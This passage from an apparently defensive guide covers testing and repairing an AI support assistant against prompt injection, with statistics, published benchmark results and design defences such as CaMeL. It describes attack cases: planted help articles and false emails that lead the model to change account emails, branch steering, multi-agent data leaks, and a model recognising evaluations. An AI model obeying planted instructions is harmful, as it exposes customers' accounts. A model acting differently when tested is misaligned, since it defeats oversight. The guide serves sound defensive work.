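Settings can change a result as much as the choice of model. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning level its products use, and capability tests at the highest. A retailer that chooses the model for its capability scores and copies those settings is therefore using a configuration the safety figures don't cover. Cisco researchers found that one reasoning setting halved a model's multi-turn attack rate, but they found no such variation reported on any model card they reviewed, according to Help Net Security.

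The tester also has to restore the accounts and clear the assistant's memory between trials, except when testing memory itself. If trial 40 changes the contact email and nobody changes it back, a check of only the final address will count trial 41 as a success even if the attack failed.

Before the first trial, the tester should write down what counts as an attempt. In the public competition on indirect injection, participants could try an attack several times and submit only the versions they wanted judged. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. The tester should also decide beforehand how to count timeouts and blocks by the supplier, because the rate is higher if they are left out of the total than if they count as failed attacks.

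### Reading the outcome from the records

Most of the competition's scenarios required a harmless-looking reply, so anyone grading those trials by the replies alone would have recorded thousands of successful attacks as failures. The evidence of whether an attack on the support assistant succeeded is in the account record, the payment system, the outgoing mail and the log of tool calls.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary code to compare the state of a simulated mailbox or bank account before and after each trial. It does not use a language model as the grader because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too. A model that grades the support assistant by reading the stranger's email could be hijacked in the same way.

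Judging some outcomes requires reading the agent's reply. A database query can detect a changed contact email, but not a customer's address paraphrased in a reply. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's actions and a model to score its reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. They took the pass mark from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different pass mark could have changed the success rates even if the agents had behaved the same way.

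Even a fairly good grader can distort a low rate. Suppose attacks really succeed 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless trials. It will report

0.90 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.8%

which is almost double the true rate. In 300 trials, that means about 11 reported successes, of which only about half are real. A grader with no false alarms that misses a third of the real successes would report 1.3%. False alarms do more damage at low rates because there are so many harmless trials to misjudge. Fortunately, a person can check 11 flagged trials in an hour or so, then examine a random sample of the others to estimate how many successes the grader missed.

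### Six successes in 300 trials

The plan includes a fixed set of 300 trials. Suppose six of them violate one of the failure criteria. The attack success rate is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, but another 300 trials of the same kind might produce three successes or ten. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of successes:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

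Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of trials (300) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%. If testers used this method on many systems, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent samples of the attacks the retailer cares about. If the tester sends one email 300 times at temperature zero, the replies might be nearly identical, and the tester would learn little more than from the first few. The formula also understates the uncertainty if the set contains 30 stories with ten trials each.

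If all 300 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. (The Wilson formula, which allows for error in both directions, gives 1.3%.) If the attack fails in all 120 trials planned for help articles that try to change a contact email, its success rate could still be 2.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a success, which is more than the whole plan includes.

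Published results often report a success rate of zero without an upper limit on the true rate. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) compares three versions of a small Llama model on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. Attacks on the original version succeed 4.24% of the time, with an interval of 2.42% to 6.67%. The rates for two retrained versions are 0.91%, with an interval of 0.30% to 2.42%, and 0.00%, with no interval. These percentages are consistent with a test of 330 cases, in which three attacks would have succeeded against the first retrained version and none against the second. With no successes in 330 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.9%, so the second round of retraining may have added no security.

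When no attack succeeds, testers can also report the result as a minimum cost to the attacker. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a research nonprofit, describes 1,500 jailbreak attacks on each of four models. None produced a "universal jailbreak" of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding one above $14,200 instead of calling the models immune. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, so a model could answer some of those requests and still score zero.

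### What fifty attempts can do

A stranger whose first email fails can send another. If every attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Replacing 2% with the ends of the Wilson interval gives a range from a little over a third to nearly 90%. A success rate that seems negligible for one email can therefore be serious for an assistant that accepts any number of emails.

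Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of that model, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so early attempts succeed on the easy ones and further attempts add little.

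An attacker who can choose which kind of attempt to make may succeed much more often than the formula predicts. Suppose that 30 of the retailer's 300 trials were emails asking for a new contact address, and that all six successes were among them. The success rate for those emails is 20%, with a Wilson interval of about 9% to 37%. At 20% per attempt, a stranger who sends only emails of that kind has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. With the overall rate of 2%, the formula predicts 18%.

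Attackers can also improve with practice. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) also describes a trial in which GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine. It met all three of its goals, which included cutting an item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. When an attacker practises this way, the failed attempts happen in the simulation, where the owner of the live system can't count them.

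### Comparing two versions

Small tests can mislead someone choosing between two systems. In the comparison of attack collections, one retrained copy of a model was hijacked in 19 of 40 cases (47.5%) and the other in 11 of 40 (27.5%). Despite the 20-point gap, the Wilson intervals overlap, at about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 41 percentage points, so the results don't rule out equal hijack rates.

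That calculation treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of 40 cases, but both copies faced the same 40. A paired analysis compares the copies case by case and ignores the cases where both gave the same result, because those don't help to tell the copies apart.

The totals alone are not enough for this analysis, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases beat both copies. Suppose every case that beat the second copy also beat the first. The copies would then differ on eight cases, all in favour of the second copy. If the two were equally secure, a split that one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the copies failed on entirely different cases, they would differ on 30 cases, split 19 to 11, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The comparison is further complicated because each total comes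 from the attack that worked best against that copy, which may not have been the same attack for both.

The retailer's tester should keep the result of every case, so that a later analysis can compare two models case by case. That analysis should group repeated trials of the same case, because ten runs of one story don't amount to ten independent cases.

### Averages, and whether the assistant still works

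An average success rate depends on which attacks the tester included. If the retailer doubled the number of refund trials and none of the new ones succeeded, the overall rate would fall while the danger to customers' accounts stayed the same. The test report should therefore give the number of successes and trials for each priority path, with the worst path first.

*AutoDojo* (2026), an automated extension of AgentDojo, reports that success rates can vary widely within one kind of work. On simulated banking tasks, its attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. Someone testing the support assistant should therefore try both "please sort out my order" and "please refund order 1234". Cisco wants model providers to publish a separate success rate for each attack strategy,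 according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

An attack success rate also says nothing about whether the assistant is still any use. A support assistant that refuses every request would have a perfect score. AgentDojo deals with this by reporting three measures, which apply to the retailer as follows:

| AgentDojo's measure | Definition | In the support assistant |
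|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks solved with no attack present | A customer with a broken lamp gets her $45 refund |
| Utility under attack | Share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effect | A customer asks how to clean a lamp, the search returns a planted article, and she gets a correct answer and nothing else |
| Targeted attack success rate | Share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met | The planted article changes her contact email |

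The last two measures do not add up to 100%. An assistant that notices the planted text and abandons the conversation has stopped the attack but hasn't told the customer how to clean her lamp.

Filters can have this effect on a large scale. In *AutoDojo*'s test of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the filter PIGuard reduced a fixed attack's success rate from under 10% to zero. It also reduced benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time in banking. Another filter, PromptGuard, discards any document it flags, along with any information in it that the agent needs. Under one attack, an agent behind PromptGuard completed 16.19% of its users' tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. An agent trained to check each action against the user's request completed 58.10%, although it let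 slightly more attacks through.

A weak agent can also look secure because it isn't capable of doing the attacker's task, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's task as an ordinary request. The retailer can do the same by having a logged-in customer ask to change her own contact email. If the assistant can't do that, its failure to change the email for a stranger isn't evidence that it resists attacks.

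Another useful measure in AgentDojo counts a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds. If three attacks each work on a different 10% of cases, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds in 30% of cases.

### What the laboratories publish

AI developers report prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which gives success rates for one attempt and for 15. The card uses a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks over 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added figures for GPT-5.6 to its card on 3 August. Gray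 Swan has since launched its own Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers newer models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its results.

| Model | Test | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |
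| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser attacks, without safeguards | 3.7% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser attacks, with safeguards | 0% over 129 scenarios | The Space Lab |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Frontier Hazard Tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
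| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Frontier Hazard Tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Reported attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol include 0.05% and 20.0%. The 0.05% figure is for single attacks typed directly to the model by an attacker whose earlier attacks OpenAI had used in training. The 20.0% figure comes from a competitor's card and is for up to 15 indirect attacks from an outside company's benchmark. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's own results were also worse when attacks arrived through tools and external content. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, scores the model's robustness at 1.000 for connectors but 0.910 for function calling, which is closer to how the support assistant works.

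Anthropic's figures also vary with where the attack arrives. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, the model did far worse in a browser.

After no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Dividing three by the 129 scenarios tested gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed, and that limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. The result also depends on Anthropic's safeguards, which check the text the model receives and review risky actions before they happen. A retailer that connects the same model to its own harness may not get those safeguards.

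Some published claims contain no success rate. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra resists injections better than GPT-5.6 Sol helps a buyer choose between the two but not estimate the risk of using either. The commentator Zvi calls Argon's resistance to prompt injection world class in *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's safety documents. He also complains that many scores in those documents are hard to interpret, and that Google changes which older model it compares Argon with so that Argon always wins.

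A newer version is not always more secure either. OpenAI saw regressions in GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models' refusals in response, according to passages from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising an evaluation, which is a reason to make the retailer's invented customers and emails look as real as possible.

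### What a buyer can infer

Published rates are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% on Gray Swan's tracker is large enough to rule out a supplier for an assistant that processes strangers' email. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% means very little, because the figures come from different publications and may not involve the same attacks. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, although Anthropic uses Gray Swan's attack tools in system cards.

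A buyer should ask the supplier for the success rate on the type of tool use closest to that in its own product, along with the number of attempts, the model's settings and the safeguards in place. It should also ask for results by scenario, because an average of 2.0% over 28 equally weighted scenarios could mean that every scenario is at 2%, or that one is at 56% and the rest are at zero.

The support assistant's success rate could be higher or lower than any of these figures, depending on what the retailer builds around the model. The retailer could choose the model with the best score in the table and still lose an account to the stranger's false story, because a benchmark of planted instructions may not include anything like it.

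## Fixing what was found and testing again

Suppose the tests confirm what the retailer's threat model predicted. In some trials the stranger's email changes a customer's contact address, and in others a planted help article does the same. The retailer now has a list of findings, a limited budget and several vendors offering products. Some repairs would close an attack path completely, while others would only make each attempt less likely to succeed, so an attacker who sends fifty emails might still get through.

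### The order of repairs

David C makes a similar distinction in the NCSC's advice on reducing the risk of prompt injection. The advice has four parts: awareness, secure design, making injection harder, and monitoring. Under secure design, he tells developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which give the same answer to the same request every time. He lists marking untrusted text separately, as a way to lower the chance that a model follows a planted instruction. He warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

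The advice does not rank individual repairs. A team can do that by assuming that the attacker has already fooled the model, then working out what each repair would still prevent:

1. **An authorisation check in ordinary code, against the real user's identity.** The forbidden action fails whatever the model proposes.
2. **Fewer permissions.** The model cannot misuse a tool or a record that it cannot reach.
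3. **Separating the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts.** Planted text cannot add an action, though it can still corrupt an answer.
4. **Confirmation by a person.** The outcome depends on who approves and how carefully.
5. **Filters and model training.** These lower the odds of fooling the model, so they prevent nothing once it has happened.

The retailer may have to do the work in a different order, because it could install a filter in a day but might take months to pass each customer's identity through to the account system. In the meantime, it can switch off the contact-email tool.

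*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also recommends fixing the system around the model over fixing the model itself. It proposes separating instructions from data, granting the least privilege a task needs, and controlling where information flows. It predicts that these measures would eliminate a large fraction of attacks, but this is a judgement based on case studies. The paper also lists research problems that developers would have to solve first.

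### Identity checks and permissions

The orders and account systems recognise only the service account. The main repair is for the harness to pass on proof of which customer has logged in, and for each system to check that customer's rights. A customer who types a stranger's order number will then get the same refusal as on the website. An email proves very little about its sender, so a request by email should give no access to an account until the sender logs in.

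Checking ownership does not stop an attack through the planted article, so the account system also needs proof that the customer wants this particular change. It can send a code to the old address, in a message that shows the new one, and make the change only after the customer returns the code. Instagram's account recovery failed because it had no comparable check on the address.

Small details decide whether the code works:

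- The account system has to compare the code itself. If the model judges whether the code is right, the stranger can try to talk his way past it.
- The tool's result must not include the code, because the result enters the context and the model could repeat it to the stranger.
- Each code should work for one account and one new address, so that nobody can obtain a code for a harmless change and use it for another.

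Real customers can also have the problem the stranger described. A customer who has lost access to her old mailbox cannot receive the code. The retailer needs another route for her, perhaps an employee who checks her identity and a few days' delay before the change takes effect, and an attacker will try that route next.

Reducing permissions often takes less work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) discusses a furniture retailer's chatbot much like the support assistant. In the paper's simplest pattern, the model only selects from a fixed list of actions, such as referring a customer to the settings page to change a password, and never sees the results. The retailer could treat contact emails the same way by removing the tool that changes them and having the assistant send a link to the settings page, where the website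 already asks for the password. The order-lookup tool could return the delivery status without the address, and the refund system could total the refunds for each order, which would stop the two $175 payments for one chair.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planted text unlikely in their example retailer's help material, because employees write the material and the company could trace whoever planted it. This report's invented retailer can't assume the same, because it lets suppliers edit its help articles.

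Code changes can't prevent some kinds of harm. For example, the refund system can confirm that a customer bought a lamp, but not that it arrived broken. The retailer can limit how much each customer may claim without an employee's review and accept some fraud below that limit, as shops did before chatbots.

### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

The best-known design for separating reading from acting is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Suppose a logged-in customer asks the assistant to find the cleaning instructions for her lamp and email them to her, and a supplier has planted text in the relevant help article.

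1. A planning model receives the customer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the article.
2. The planning model writes a short program: look up the order, search the articles, extract the cleaning instructions, and email them to the customer.
3. The interpreter runs the program. When the search returns the article, the interpreter stores the text under a variable name, and the planning model never sees it.
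4. A second, quarantined model reads the article and extracts the instructions. It has no tools. The planted text may fool it completely, but all it can do is return the wrong text.
5. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with the retailer's security policies. One policy might forbid sending order details to any address that did not come from the customer's account.

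The program contains no call to the contact-email tool, so nothing in the article can change the address. Programmers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the available actions and the conditions for taking them are fixed before any untrusted text arrives.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five recent models. It adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent gives work to others, and ran 949 attacked cases on each model. One of the researchers, Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The reduction varied widely between models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers used no security policies, so these figures reflect the fixed plan alone.

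On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but on four of its five models CaMeL also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most. The earlier *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) was more favourable, describing CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's.

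Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If a customer writes "please sort out my order", the right action depends on whether the parcel is late, lost or broken, and the program needs a branch for each. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can try another tool, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. Developers also have to describe the exact format of every tool's results in advance.

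### What CaMeL leaves open

For the retailer, the main limit is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. The stranger's false story is a request, so the planning model would write a correct program to change the contact email and the interpreter would run it. CaMeL would block the attack through help articles, but changes to the contact email would still need the identity check.

Planted text can also corrupt the answers that a program uses. In a formal analysis, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows a quarantined model copying private notes into a reply that the program then sends. Labels on the data can block that leak, but some programs still have a subtler one. If the program chooses between two branches based on the quarantined model's answer, an attacker can make the answer depend on a secret and learn the secret by observing which branch runs. CaMeL's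 programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of the language make strong guarantees about information flow hard to achieve.

The protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge included the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Every successful attack that remained in their benchmark worked this way. Their fix gives each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner cannot see. No attack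 succeeded after that, but the change lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a long program with branches for whatever the screen might show. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed unprotected, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt.

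They also describe an attack, branch steering, that the fixed plan does not prevent. An advertiser disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the advertiser's site. A later defence, COBRA, checks the requests that leave the computer, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how COBRA could judge the meaning of free text or detect harm behind an otherwise valid request.

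Less restrictive designs may suit some firms better. *AutoDojo* tested Progent, which limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace that value to the user. Neither reduced ordinary task completion by more than seven points, although four of *AutoDojo*'s researchers also designed ROPE. ROPE would reject a contact address from a supplier's article, but it could accept one from the stranger's email if the system treated the stranger as the user.

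The support assistant has only four tools, so it can use a simpler separation. A model without tools reads the help articles and writes the answer about the lamp, and the harness shows that answer to the customer. The harness must keep the answer out of the context of the model that can use tools, or the planted text will reach that model one step later.

### Approval by a person

Meta's Rule of Two relies on supervision, such as a person's approval, when an agent needs all three of the rule's risky properties. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though the paper does not measure how often. They add that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

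Suppose 2% of the stranger's emails lead the model to propose a new address, the attempts are independent, and an employee has to approve each proposal. If the employee habitually approves nine out of ten, the takeover rate is 1.8% per email, and a stranger who sends 50 emails has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. If the employee rejects nine out of ten, the chance over 50 emails is still almost 10%.

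Approval works better when employees see few requests and have good evidence for each. The assistant's summary is poor evidence because the stranger may have fooled the model that wrote it. Employees need facts from the account system, such as whether the sender's email address has ever been linked to the account. If the contract allows deceiving staff, the tester can measure how well approval works by adding fake requests to the employees' queue and counting how many they approve.

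### Filters and training

Many firms buy a gateway, a filter that inspects the prompts going into a model and the replies coming out. It does not inspect the tool calls in between, so a polite conversation can pass the filter even as those calls give an attacker control of an account.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports a case from the vendor Rein Security. Rein says that an unnamed retailer's assistant filtered its main chat more strictly than the search field in the same app, and that its researchers used the search field in a chain of attacks that let them run their own code on the retailer's systems. Rein also says the retailer had not fixed the faults four months after hearing of them. Outsiders cannot check these claims without the retailer's name, and Rein has an interest in its conclusion that firms should monitor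 what agents do. Even so, the blind spot is real, and a tester can look for it by comparing the gateway's log with the record of tool calls.

Filters that do examine retrieved text can still miss attacks written to avoid them. In *AutoDojo*'s tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Even models retrained on PIPETTE's varied attacks still failed in some cases. Filters and retraining are worth having as extra layers because they stop careless attackers and leave fewer bad proposals for employees to judge, but the retailer should not treat either as the fix for a path that leads to a customer's account.

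On the four priority paths, the repairs and the remaining risks look like this:

| Path | Main repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or email to a change of contact email | The account system requires a code from the old address | The stranger tries the route for customers who have lost their mailbox |
| Help article to a change of contact email | The same code, and a model without tools to read the articles | The customer enters the code without reading the message |
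| Order lookup, then a reply | The orders system checks the customer's rights, and order details go only to the address on the account | Planted text hides data in a link, unless the harness removes outside links and images |
| Any source to a refund | The refund system checks the purchase and limits the total for each order | A real customer lies about damage |

### When a patch moves the weakness

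A fix can close one attack route and leave a related one open. In the summer of 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security reported several such cases in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He tested the agents in their default configurations on the companies' own code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*.

Prompt injection delivered these attacks, but Meged attributed the flaws to the harness. One part of a harness might approve a command because it only reads data, and another part might publish the command's output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they can expose a secret.

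Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes how the companies responded:

- Anthropic patched three flaws in succession, each of which Meged found after the previous patch, and has since added new security features.
- Google gave its flaw the highest possible severity score and redesigned how its agent decides what to trust.
- OpenAI split a workflow into isolated jobs, because a later stage with more power had accepted text from an earlier stage as trusted.

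Anthropic also paid Meged a bounty in each round. He told Help Net Security that each fix closed the specific hole and that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. But he could tell from each patch where the boundary had moved, and therefore where to look next. He thinks paying for one bug at a time can make a shared design fault look like a series of closed cases.

Meged builds automated penetration-testing agents for Novee, so he benefits if firms believe their existing checks are inadequate. Most of what the press reported about the companies' responses also comes from him. Still, the companies patched the flaws, and Google's severity score supports his view of how serious one of them was.

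He proposes checking trust again when a later stage uses data, instead of relying on an earlier label. The retailer's harness might label an article search "read-only" and therefore safe, then use the result as the text of an outgoing email. For each such label, the tester should find out what the next stage does with the data.

### What the retest should measure

Repeating the original attack is the minimum. The retest also has to record how often the attacker fools the model and how often that causes harm, because a good repair may change only the second number. Suppose the tester sends the same 300 versions of the stranger's email before and after the retailer introduces the code:

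| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the stranger's address | 6 | 6 |
| The contact email on the account changes | 6 | 0 |
| The owner receives a code she did not request | 0 | 6 |

If the retest counted only successful injections, the rate would be 2% both times, and the retailer might conclude that the code check was useless. Counting only takeovers would hide that the model is as easy to fool as before, which matters if a new tool lacks the check. In the terms that Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed, the repair has turned a confirmed penetration into behavioural susceptibility.

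Zero takeovers in 300 emails would normally be consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%. The tester can get stronger evidence here by bypassing the model and sending the account system requests with no code, a wrong code, an expired code, a used code, and codes issued for a different account or address. The tester should also try guessing repeatedly, since a six-digit code has only a million possibilities and is weak unless the system limits attempts. These tests, with a review of the source code that checks the codes, are better evidence about the rule than another thousand emails would be.

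The tester then needs new attacks, designed with knowledge of the repair, to look for ways around it. The tester checks whether the stranger can change the phone number on the account and use the new number to recover the account, and whether an employee will accept the lost-mailbox story. The tester also checks whether an attacker can send a customer so many codes that she enters one to make the messages stop.

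The retest should also include honest customers. Customers who can still open their old mailbox should be able to change their email address without help, and the tester should record how long everyone else waits for an employee. If the new rule stops every stranger but also locks out every customer who has changed jobs, the retailer will soon be under pressure to remove it.

### When to test again

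A result applies to the system that the tester attacked. The change in the system determines how much of the test to repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or new settings | The fixed set, the honest requests and the best attacks on each path |
| An edit to the system prompt | The fixed set and the honest requests, with new attacks on any rule that the edit touches |
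| A new tool, or a new ability in an old one | Attacks from every source of text against that tool, alone and in combination with the others |
| A new source of data, including memory | Planted text from that source against every tool |
| A wider permission or a looser approval rule | Direct requests without the model, then every path that uses the permission |
| A second agent | Attacks that pass through one agent's output into the other's instructions |
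| A repair | The original attack, and new attempts to get around the repair |

The system needs to be tested again when the model changes, even if the filter stays the same. Adapted attacks against PIGuard succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% of the time on Gemini-2.5-Flash, so a retailer that kept PIGuard but switched from Gemini-2.5-Flash to GPT-4o-mini would be much more exposed to these attacks.

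The direct requests are cheap and return the same result every time, so the retailer can run them automatically with every software release. Trials with the model cost more, and the retailer may not know when it needs them, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name. The retailer should ask the supplier for a version that will not change and for notice before it is withdrawn. If the supplier offers neither, the retailer can run a small part of the fixed set every day and call the tester back when the results shift. A yearly retest is sensible even if nothing on the retailer's side has changed, because attackers will have learned new methods.
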